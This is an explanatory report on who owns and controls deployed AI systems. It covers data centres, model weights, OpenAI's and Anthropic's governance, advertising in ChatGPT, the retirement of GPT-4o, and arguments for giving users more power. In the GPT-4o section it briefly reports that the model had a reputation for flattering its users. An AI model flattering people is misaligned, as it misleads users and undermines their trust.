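# Who owns and controls deployed AI systems, and how power over them could move from firms to users

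## The parts of a deployed AI system and what it means to own or control them

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the service, rules, data and computers that put it into use. Examples include OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, the software a bank uses to score loan applicants, and the software that assigns jobs to delivery couriers. Companies own most of these systems and decide how they behave, what they cost, what happens to users' data and when a service closes. Campaigners, researchers and some governments have proposed ways to move part of that power to the people who use the systems, through law, competition or changes in who owns the companies.

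The proposals affect different parts of a system, and the parts seldom have a single owner. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for dealings between organisations that build or deploy AI. In about 13,000 documents, it found some 9,700 organisations supplying, financing, owning or partnering with one another. The search started from 36 model developers and could not include private deals, so the true network is larger.

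### From a question to a reply

Suppose a woman in Dublin opens ChatGPT on her phone and asks for a letter of complaint to her broadband supplier. The app sends her request and the earlier messages in the conversation to OpenAI's servers. Software there adds text she does not see, including the company's instructions on how the model should behave and perhaps web search results. Filters check the request for prohibited content. Chips in a data centre then run the whole text through the model, which calculates the probability of each possible next word fragment. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the letter is complete. Filters may also check the letter before the app displays it, and OpenAI stores the exchange in her account.

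**Chips and data centre.** Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which building handled her request, but suppose it was the large site in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe (2025), the site's developer, announced a $15 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment platform Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund it. JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. The cloud company Oracle leases the site for 15 years, The Decoder reported. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips, which Nvidia designed, and OpenAI as their user. Epoch estimates that by November 2026 the site had the computing power of about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

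Specialist AI developers usually rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), whereas Google's and Meta's AI laboratories belong to parent companies that own very large stocks of chips. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This pattern may shift a little. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google-designed chips in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* describes a plan to install chips designed by OpenAI, though OpenAI would still lease the building.

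**Training data.** The developer uses training data to adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. The model does not look up this data as it writes. Ownership of the data is spread among authors, publishers, social media platforms, firms such as Scale AI that supply labelled examples, and users. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its ownership and licensing as increasingly contested, especially for user-generated material and sensitive fields such as health care. The Dublin letter may also become training data. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the company may use conversations to develop and improve its services, and a user who does not want hers to train models has to opt out in her settings.

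**Model weights** are the numbers that training produces, stored in files that anyone with a copy and enough hardware could run. The developer usually owns them and keeps them secret. OpenAI reserves all rights in its services and, as far as the law allows, forbids users to reverse engineer its models. Another company can still hold a right to use the weights. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, which was exclusive until the two companies amended their agreement. Some developers instead publish their weights under a licence for anyone to download.

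**Instructions, filters and application.** To make a product, software joins a model to prompts, search, tools and guardrails. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) treats this software as its own layer. OpenAI supplies both the model and the app for ChatGPT, but elsewhere two companies often share the work. A firm that builds a tutoring app on a rented model, for example, owns the app and writes its instructions, while the model's owner may keep its own filters underneath. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that application developers send text in and get text back without necessarily seeing how the model works. The tutoring firm may therefore be unable to explain an answer its own app gives.

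**Account and stored conversations.** The woman in Dublin owns what she typed, and OpenAI assigns her whatever rights it has in the reply. This settles ownership only between her and OpenAI, so another user may receive nearly the same letter and own that copy. OpenAI owns the service that stores her conversations, and it can suspend her account for reasons that include a breach of its rules or a risk of harm. If she had signed up with a work email address, her employer could, after notice, have taken over the account, read its contents and locked her out. When a company is the customer from the start, the company rather than the employee owns the questions and answers under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, again only as between the company and OpenAI.

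### Three rights inside ownership

Many legal theorists treat ownership as a bundle of rights whose contents vary from case to case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) traces this view to the jurist Tony Honoré, and adds that some theorists instead see property as a single relation between a person and a thing. The bundle is the more useful picture for AI systems because different parties often hold different rights over the same system. The three rights that matter most are the right to direct an asset, the right to keep what it earns and the right to sell it. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, defines a firm's owners by the first two alone, as the people entitled both to control it and to take its net earnings.

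Someone who holds every share in a small chatbot company has all three. She can rewrite the bot's instructions, take the profit and sell the business. A holder of Class C shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a financial stake in the company and can sell it on any trading day, but has no vote, as the think tank Common Wealth points out in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*. A nonprofit's board directs the organisation, but nobody may keep the surplus for themselves, which is why Hansmann calls such firms ownerless. A mortgage lender neither runs a building nor collects the rent, but may seize and sell it if the borrower stops paying. If the lenders at Abilene took the usual security for their loans, they have that right over buildings where ChatGPT runs.

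The user owns her letter and can print it, post it or sell it. But she has no say over the service that holds it, she cannot transfer her account to anyone else, and OpenAI does not promise to keep the service running for any particular period. Although she owns the text, she has agreed not to use it to develop a model that competes with OpenAI's.

### Control without ownership

Control is the ability to take, block or reverse a decision about a system, with or without owning it. Hansmann uses the word more narrowly, for formal rights such as electing a company's board. In his usage, shareholders who barely use their votes still have control, and "separation of ownership from control" is a contradiction. The broader, practical sense is more useful for finding out who could change what a chatbot does tomorrow.

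Much control of this sort comes from contracts. An employer who can lock a worker out of her chatbot account has it, as does a franchisor that can set the business practices of hotels other people own. Common Wealth sees the big cloud companies as having similar control over the firms that sell software through their marketplaces. Control can also come from law. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the owner of a building in a historic district may run it as a shop or a hotel but may not demolish it. An authority with the legal power to order a chatbot off the market would have similar control over the chatbot's owner.

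A company can also gain control by supplying something that the other party cannot do without. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, paid part of the money as credit for its own cloud, and for years was the only company running OpenAI's models. Common Wealth concluded that Microsoft had made OpenAI its "satellite" without buying it, with early access to the technology and a chance to steer the research. It is hard to tell from outside how much Microsoft did steer it. The dependence did not last. OpenAI grew dissatisfied with the computing capacity it was getting, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder cites, and made its separate deal with Oracle. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the two companies were increasingly developing AI apart, although Microsoft still held roughly 27% of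 OpenAI. Microsoft kept its shares but lost its exclusive position when the two companies renegotiated. Anyone who gains control over a system by contract, including users, risks losing it in the same way.

### The people concerned

Control over an AI system affects people in different ways. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes power over someone as the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and names three ways of exercising it: by affecting their interests, their options, or their beliefs and desires. An automated loan refusal harms the applicant's interests, a chatbot's refusal to produce a certain image takes away an option, and a search engine's ranking shapes what people believe.

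An end user is a person who uses a system directly, whether or not they pay for it. An affected person is someone a system makes decisions about or whose life its use affects, and who may never have used it. Workers managed by a system get their tasks from it or have their work measured by it. The people whose data trained a system may not know that it exists. Citizens have a stake through the laws and public money that shape what companies may build.

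| Group | Food delivery app | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| End users | Customers, couriers and restaurant staff, each with their own version of the app | Loan officers who read the score |
| Affected persons | Pedestrians on the couriers' routes; restaurants the app does not list | Loan applicants |
| Workers managed by the system | Couriers | Loan officers, if the bank penalises them for departing from the score |
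| People whose data trained it | Past customers and couriers, whose orders and trips taught it to predict delivery times | Earlier borrowers, whose repayments and defaults taught it to predict risk |
| Citizens | Voters whose representatives write road and employment law | Voters whose representatives decide what data lenders may use |

Customers and couriers are both end users of the delivery app, but a shorter promised delivery time benefits customers and puts pressure on couriers. The users of a credit score are banks, so giving users control of it would leave out the loan applicant, who has the most at stake. She may not even have a contract with the firm that calculates the score. Contracts between other people can still protect her. For example, OpenAI's users promise OpenAI not to use the chatbot's output about a person to make decisions on credit, housing or employment.

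The groups overlap. Lazar mentions artists whose pictures helped train image generators and who now compete with the generators for work, so they are both data contributors and affected persons. Some workers also don't quite fit any of the rows. Common Wealth's *Take Back the Future* (2024) lists poorly paid data labellers and content moderators among the people shut out of decisions. These workers help make the systems rather than being managed by them.

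### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people can respond to an organisation that is failing them. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within by complaining, protesting or voting, which he called voice.

A ChatGPT user can leave easily but has less say in how the service is run. She can close her account at any time, and OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of a higher subscription price or a change that materially harms users. If she does not accept a change in the terms, she must stop using the service. She can appeal against a suspension, complain through a form and sue in her local courts. She can also send suggestions, which OpenAI may use without paying her, but the terms give her no vote on how the model behaves. Leaving is harder for other groups. A courier who leaves a delivery app loses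 the income from it, and a loan applicant has no account to close with the system that scores her.

Some proposed measures would widen exit or voice, and others would change who owns the system:

- Rights to contest automated decisions would let a person learn that a system has decided something about them, get reasons, and have the decision changed if it is wrong.
- Switching measures lower the cost of leaving, through portability (taking one's data to another service), interoperability (separate services that work together) and models that people can download and run themselves.
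- A data cooperative is an organisation, governed by its members, that holds or manages their data and sets the terms on which others may use it.
- Votes, panels and other forms of user governance give users a part in deciding a system's rules while the firm goes on owning it.
- In a platform cooperative, the workers or the users of a digital service, or both together, own and govern it.
- Public AI means systems or components that public bodies provide for public purposes and answer for.
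- With a public shareholding, a government or public fund owns part of an AI company, and so has a claim on its profits and, depending on the shares, a vote.

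## Finding out who controls a particular system

The owner of an AI system may not control it, so tracing control starts with decisions. A control inventory lists the main decisions about a system and records who makes each one, who can block it, who can reverse it, and who can remove the people who made it.

For a chatbot, seven decisions cover most of what users care about: how the model behaves by default, what the service costs and who may use it, whether it carries advertising, how the firm uses and keeps conversations, when it suspends an account, when it withdraws a model, and whether the firm is sold. The list is different for other kinds of systems. For credit-scoring software, it would have to include the score below which a bank refuses a loan.

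### The documents

Terms of service and privacy policies show what a firm may do without asking users, how much notice it owes them and how they can respond. Behaviour documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude, describe how the firm wants its model to act. The firm can amend all of these documents, and they reveal little about who makes decisions inside the firm.

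A company's charter sets out its classes of shares and who elects its directors. A company that sells shares to the public also has to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, is the fullest public account of who governs that company. OpenAI has not listed its shares but may do so in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). The most useful document on OpenAI's governance is a memorandum it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025.

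Some of the documents are private. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), reports that the company's charter referred to a voting agreement and a trust agreement that nobody outside could read three weeks before Anthropic's filing. The inventory should list such cases as "unknown". The last step is to look up what happened when somebody last used a power, because a right on paper may fail in practice.

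### Who controls ChatGPT

ChatGPT belongs to a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The foundation owns about 26% of the shares, but its control comes from a special Class N share. Bracy and Aguilar (2026), two critics of the company's October 2025 restructuring, explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this share gives the foundation almost complete power over who sits on the board. The foundation could sell its whole 26% and still choose the directors. Microsoft's slightly larger stake does not let it appoint any directors.

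The foundation also has some power over safety. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The extent of this power is unclear because, as Bracy and Aguilar point out, the articles of incorporation give the foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining the phrase.

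Most of the people who would use these powers also sit on the company board that the powers would be used against. The foundation's board has 11 members, and only two of them, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are not also on the company's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The foundation may also have a financial reason not to use its powers. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to a valuation reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so a decision that hurts the company's profits also reduces the foundation's assets.

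The foundation's power has had one real test, in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Accounts differ on whether safety was part of the reason for the dismissal. An independent review that Stokel-Walker cites attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The board had the legal right to remove the chief executive but could not make the removal last. An inventory from that month should have listed the staff, and Microsoft as their possible employer, among those able to reverse the decision.

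No one outside the foundation elects its board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee it, and they required safety commitments as a condition of consenting to the restructuring. California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI, according to Bracy and Aguilar.

### Who controls Claude

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of them through a special Class T share. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide, including the other three seats. Neither share pays its holder anything.

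Popular AI (2026) warns in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the 50.1% and the trust's majority apply to different votes, so adding them together makes no sense. The founders cannot elect the whole board, and the trust has no vote on general shareholder resolutions. The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. It picks most of the people who supervise the managers, and the managers decide how Claude behaves.

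Public investors who buy the ordinary Class A shares divide the remaining 49.9% of the general vote. According to the prospectus, they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any matter. Lichtenberg (2026) explains an exception in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Founder control of this kind is common among technology companies. At the end of 2023, Google's founders had 51.5% of the votes in Alphabet, by Common Wealth's count.

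Large investors have less formal power at Anthropic than their stakes suggest. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google 13.4%, all in shares with no general vote. Both also supply Anthropic with computing, and contracts give its suppliers rights over matters such as when it can draw on promised finance. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used those rights to pressure the company.

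The trust's trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors after notifying the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, as Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), carried by KSL. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

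The trust can also lose influence by leaving board seats unfilled. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and the trust had still not filled the seat in early October. Its appointees then held three of the six occupied seats, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

### The two inventories compared

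The table lists all seven decisions. "Management" means the chief executive and the staff who report to him. At either firm, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the foundation, the trust or the founders can replace the directors they elect.

| Decision | Who takes it | Who else can block or reverse it | What one user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | Management | The board; at OpenAI also the foundation's safety committee, if it treats the matter as one of safety | Adjust the tone or add instructions in her own chats |
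| Price and access | Management | The board | Change plan or leave |
| Advertising | Management | The board | Pay for a plan without advertisements, or leave |
| Use and retention of conversations | Management, within data protection law | The board; data protection authorities; courts | Opt out of training; delete chats |
| Suspension of an account | Staff and automated checks | Management; courts | Appeal |
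| Withdrawal of a model | Management | The board | Protest or leave |
| Sale of the firm | The board, with a shareholder vote | At OpenAI, the foundation, by replacing directors; at Anthropic, the trust's directors or the founders; competition authorities at both | Nothing, unless she owns voting shares |

The two firms' elaborate governance matters most for the sale of the firm and the release of dangerous models. At both firms, managers decide everything an ordinary user encounters from day to day, and the only people inside the company who can overrule them are directors, whom users do not elect. Outside bodies can be more effective on particular issues. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks while it made changes.

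### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked there for two years, resigned the same week and gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted. OpenAI argued that advertising would pay for wider access to the service. It promised to label the advertisements, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing what the model wrote. It also said that advertisers would not see conversations, that users could turn off personalised advertisements, and that there would always be a paid plan without advertisements.

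Hitzig accepted much of this. She does not think advertising is immoral, and she noted that the best subscriptions to ChatGPT and its rivals cost $200 to $250 a month, more than most people can afford. She expected the first advertisements to follow the rules, but she worried about later versions. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and a company that earns money from advertising has a growing reason to loosen its own restrictions on using such material. As a sign that this might have begun, she cited reports that OpenAI already tuned its model to raise the number of daily users, although its principles forbid pursuing engagement solely for advertising revenue. This is weak evidence of a breach, since a company may want more daily users for many reasons, and the word "solely" allows OpenAI to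 pursue engagement partly for advertising revenue.

The inventory makes Hitzig's point more exact. Management made the decision. The company's board could have stopped it, and the foundation could have replaced the board. The safety committee could have stepped in only if manipulation by advertisers counts as a safety matter, which the articles leave open. Users could pay, change a setting or leave. Hitzig could argue from inside the company and then resign.

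She offered three remedies, and they do different things to the inventory:

- A surcharge on businesses that use AI to replace paid work would subsidise free access for everyone else. It would weaken the motive for advertising but leave the same people in charge of it.
- A board of independent experts and representatives of users would have binding authority over which conversations advertisers' systems may draw on, what counts as a material change of policy, and what the company tells users. This would put someone new in the "block" column.
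- An independent trust or cooperative, on the lines of the Swiss health-data cooperative MIDATA, would take control of the data itself and have a legal duty to act for users.

Anthropic, by contrast, says it will never run advertisements on Claude. Users who dislike advertising may well prefer that policy, but they have no more power to preserve it than ChatGPT users had to keep advertisements out of ChatGPT.

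### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many people had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year, and users protested. Some said they had lost a companion, others said the new model was colder or had disrupted their work, and many threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

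On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had built what they liked about it into newer models, with settings for warmth and tone. Users campaigned again, but this time OpenAI removed the model.

The same users succeeded in August but failed in February, using the same methods. In August, OpenAI wanted to keep their subscriptions and could easily bring the model back. By February, most customers had moved on. Users had influence only as long as the company found it worth giving way. They also could not take the model elsewhere, because OpenAI keeps its weights secret.

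The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's following among people who could choose it, because it counts free users, who by then could not select the model. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, by Hitzig's figure, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people. OpenAI chose the statistic, and nobody outside the company had the data to calculate a better one.

OpenAI may still have been right to retire GPT-4o. The model had a reputation for flattering its users, and the company faces several wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm. Anyone the model had harmed also had a stake in its future, but a vote among its most devoted users would have left them out.

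### Easy mistakes

OpenAI collects ratings and suggestions, and has run exercises asking the public how its models should behave, but the company decides what to do with the answers, so the people who give them don't control the models. An inventory of who controls a system should list feedback beside the decision-maker's name as a source of information, without counting the people who gave it as decision-makers.

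A company's mission statement does not by itself give users a duty they can enforce. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce that duty. For a listed company, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The wording of a mission may also matter less than the agreements around it. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission during its restructuring. In *Harvard Law: Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says this made little difference because the attorneys general still require the foundation to attend to safety.

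Settings menus cause the most confusion because they do give a person real power over her own account. The woman in Dublin can opt her account out of training, but OpenAI chose the default. Most people never change a default, so a say in choosing it would affect millions of accounts.

### Five questions for any proposal

The inventory describes a system as it stands. The following questions test a plan to change it.

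1. **Is it binding?** Meta has agreed to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on whether particular posts stay up, as Hitzig notes, so those rulings change what happens even when managers disagree. A panel whose advice the company may ignore changes nothing by itself.

2. **Who sets the agenda?** OpenAI offered GPT-4o's admirers new settings for tone. It did not ask them whether the model should go. A body that can answer only the questions management puts to it may never reach the decision its members care about, so it needs a way to raise matters itself.

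3. **What information do users get?** People cannot judge a decision from figures the firm has selected. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard even to know how well such companies are governed, because the law does not require them to publish much. A serious proposal would name the data that users or their representatives can demand.

4. **Who pays?** Representatives need time, staff and technical help. If the company funds them, it can starve them. If users fund them, the poorest users may have least say, and if the state does, it may expect influence in return. Hitzig's surcharge is a reminder that somebody also has to replace the income a firm gives up.

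5. **Who can abolish it?** Facebook once let users vote on policy changes and later scrapped the votes. Yet it does not follow that a safeguard should be impossible to remove. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it on the brand's social mission and whom it could not easily dismiss. In 2021 they decided to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the next months, and in 2022 it overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights, the reverse of what they had wanted. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter conclude that such guardians work better when investors can remove them, because they will then avoid going too far. The same threat could stop them from opposing investors when it matters. A proposal should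 therefore name who can end the arrangement, by what majority and after how much notice, and whether the users it protects have any vote on it.

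## Testing the argument for moving power from firms to users

Users of ChatGPT and Claude have little say in the decisions that affect them, but this alone does not show that anyone should change it. In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024), Andrew Balch, a researcher at the University of Virginia, makes one of the most direct arguments for change. Balch argues that algorithms still treat people unjustly because of who has power over the algorithms, and that the remedy is to give users more of that power.

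### Wright's three kinds of power

Balch's framework comes from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, whose *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias* (2012) sorts power by its source. Economic power comes from controlling resources, state power from making and enforcing rules in a territory, and social power from the ability to organise people for voluntary collective action. In Wright's shorthand, these are the power to bribe, force and persuade people. OpenAI uses economic power when it rents a data centre. Italy's data protection authority used state power when it acted against OpenAI, and the users who campaigned to save GPT-4o were trying to use social power.

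Every real economy mixes economic, state and social power, and Wright asks which one controls the others. When voters elect a government that regulates a firm, social power controls economic power through the state. If the firm pays for the politicians' campaigns, economic power controls social power instead. Wright calls an economy capitalist to the extent that economic power dominates it and socialist to the extent that social power does. Because officials may answer to nobody, state ownership alone does not make an economy socialist in his sense.

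### Balch's argument in steps

Balch applies this scheme to what he calls Algorithmic Activity, meaning the research, development, training and deployment of algorithms. His argument has six premises:

1. Just institutions give everyone broadly equal access to the conditions for a flourishing life, let people take part in decisions that affect them, and leave future generations no worse off.
2. Algorithmic Activity fails on all three counts. Algorithms reproduce biases against vulnerable groups, people often do not know that an algorithm has judged them, and the industry uses up resources that later generations will need.
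3. Economic power dominates Algorithmic Activity, and it also limits what the state and the public can do about it.
4. This dominance causes the failures, because firms that work for profit pursue justice only as far as it pays.
5. Repairing algorithms one by one, to make them fairer or more transparent, leaves the dominance untouched.
6. Algorithmic Activity would be just if social power dominated it.

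Balch concludes that the balance of power must change so as to "empower end users".

He gives the most detail on the third premise. The biggest technology companies can fund larger projects than anyone else, hire the best people and buy up smaller rivals. Even free software depends on them. Meta, Google and Nvidia maintain or fund the most widely used tools for building models, and someone who downloads those tools still has to rent powerful chips, often from Amazon or Google.

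The fourth premise is much weaker. Balch shows that injustice and corporate dominance occur together, but public bodies with no profit motive also use algorithms unjustly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls immigration enforcement the clearest case of AI use that violates rights and due process, and the state runs immigration enforcement. Firms do supply some of the software governments use. Lazar points out that the head of one company could influence bail decisions across the United States by choosing how its COMPAS software defines fairness. But a court or an agency still chooses to use such a tool.

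The sixth premise also needs more support. Social power can serve justice, but Wright's definition doesn't guarantee that it will. People can organise voluntarily to feed their neighbours or to keep other people out of the neighbourhood.

### Three routes to change

Wright describes three ways of shifting power. Symbiotic change reforms existing institutions in ways that give people more power while solving a problem for those in charge. Interstitial change takes place in the gaps between those institutions, where people build alternatives such as Wikipedia or a worker-owned firm. Ruptural change (Balch spells it "raptural") breaks up the old institutions and quickly builds new ones.

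None of the three strategies has a good record. Wright knows of no case of rupture producing a democratic and egalitarian economy, and he thinks it more likely to end in authoritarian rule. Interstitial projects have improved some lives without seriously weakening the power of capital anywhere. Symbiotic reforms have reduced poverty and insecurity but left owners' core powers intact, and when Swedish unions sought real control over investment in the late 1970s, businesses strongly opposed them. Wright favours combining the strategies, so that people build alternatives, the state makes room for them, and both sides expect occasional confrontation.

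Balch illustrates the routes with a food bank. Researchers want an algorithm that gives the most food to the most people. Their first version gives almost everyone the smallest possible amount and leaves the rest for the last person in the queue.

In a symbiotic repair, the food bank's algorithm divides food fairly, and each person gets an explanation of their share and can dispute it. In an interstitial approach, the researchers start from the problem of undernutrition. They involve the food bank's patrons in designing and using the system, check which social groups it serves badly, and ask whether food could be distributed better without an algorithm. For a rupture, they would look at what keeps people hungry, such as unequal incomes, industrial farming and the way donations reach food banks.

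The example fits Balch's argument less well than he suggests. No firm seeks a profit from the food bank, and the first version fails because the researchers chose a bad target. The patrons' power also does not grow steadily. They gain a right to dispute their share at the first stage and a part in the design at the second, although Balch does not say whether they could overrule the researchers. At the third stage, he tells the researchers to follow the lead of social theorists and gives the patrons no role.

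Wright would not count the fair shares alone as symbiotic change. He calls improvements that leave power where it was "ameliorative reform." The right to dispute a share is different because it gives the patron a new power. Balch treats both the fair shares and the right to dispute them as algorithmic repair, which makes repair look more futile than it is.

### How concentrated the industry is

The evidence for Balch's third premise has grown since he wrote. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) describes how developers' need for computing power tied them to the companies that rent it out: OpenAI to Microsoft, Anthropic to Amazon and Google, and the French developer Mistral to Microsoft. Under the terms then in force, Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that might have offered an alternative, was heavily in debt and depended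 almost entirely on business from Microsoft and other very large companies.

Big firms also control how AI reaches people. Google can offer its Gemini model to everyone who uses its search engine, which a US federal court found in 2024 to be an illegal monopoly. Microsoft can add its assistant, Copilot, to office software that companies already have.

Anti-monopoly campaigners make similar complaints about the cloud. The Nation (2025) summarises a report by the Open Markets Institute, which accuses the three largest providers of opaque pricing, charging customers different amounts for the same service and making it needlessly hard to switch. Balanced Economy Project's *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom* claims that a handful of firms have extraordinary power at every level of supply, from chips to cloud services. Both groups are advocates, but Epoch AI's count of who owns the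 world's AI computing power is also evidence that power is concentrated in a few firms.

The size of ChatGPT's lead over other chatbots depends on what is counted. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimated 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, up 37% in a year, of which ChatGPT had 61.35 billion. Its lead is larger in the visits that AI assistants send to other websites. In August, 95 of every 100 came from ChatGPT and fewer than three from Gemini, according to Loupia's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites* (2026). But in June, Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini.

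All these figures could be right. A person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each, but nearly all her sessions are with ChatGPT. Session counts for chatbots' own sites and apps probably also miss much of the AI use inside search pages and word processors. Southern (2026) explains in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that the September estimate no longer includes a comparison to search engines because its publisher could not make one reliably.

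The growth in use counts against the AI Now Institute's description of AI in 2025 as an unproven technology with little market demand. Its account of concentration has held up better. OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft, but it still rents its computing from very large companies. If ChatGPT is losing customers to Gemini, they are moving to Google, one of the few firms that also own chips, a cloud business and a search engine.

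### Domination

Concentration shows that firms have power, and people can object to that power on several grounds. One comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. On this view, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer for it, even if it never does. A kind dictator who leaves his subjects alone still dominates them, because he could change his mind. Claude's users are in a similar position with Anthropic's promise not to run advertisements, because Anthropic could change its mind too.

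In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas connects this tradition with the uncontrolled power of platforms such as Google, Facebook and Uber. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, also by Maas, traces domination to the distribution of decision-making power, the technical limits of AI systems, and social structures that favour developers over the people those systems affect. Maas wants developers to deliberately "design for non-domination", taking account of regulation and the wider economy.

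Lazar argues that good results alone do not fully justify power over other people, because such power limits their freedom, places them in an unequal relationship and takes shared decisions out of their hands. Very good results may outweigh these objections, but the objections are fully answered only if the right people use the power for justified ends and through fair procedures. Those procedures include giving reasons, hearing challenges and removing people who persistently misuse the power.

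Lazar's example is the use of smartphones to trace contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. A central database would have helped human contact tracers but meant some loss of privacy. Apple and Google chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support the tracers' work. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance. He objects that two companies made the decision for everyone, when it belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

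Domination comes in degrees. An applicant who can try several banks and complain to a named official is less exposed to it than one who urgently needs a loan from the only bank in town. The second applicant lacks an effective check on the bank, but a court or regulator could provide one without a change of owner. She would be just as exposed if a council of users held the same unchecked power.

### Fair shares in common data

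A second objection is that AI firms keep too much of the value they create from other people's work. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, begins with creators whose contribution is easy to identify, such as the artist Greg Rutkowski. He had put many fantasy pictures online with full descriptions, and image generators learned to imitate his style. Licence fees could compensate people like him.

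Fees would work badly for everyone else. One person's data is worth almost nothing by itself, and most people who sell theirs through specialist companies earn between $5 and $15 a month. People also did not know what they were agreeing to. Programmers began answering one another's questions on the forum Stack Overflow in 2008, under terms that gave the company rights in what they wrote, long before it sold AI developers access to those answers.

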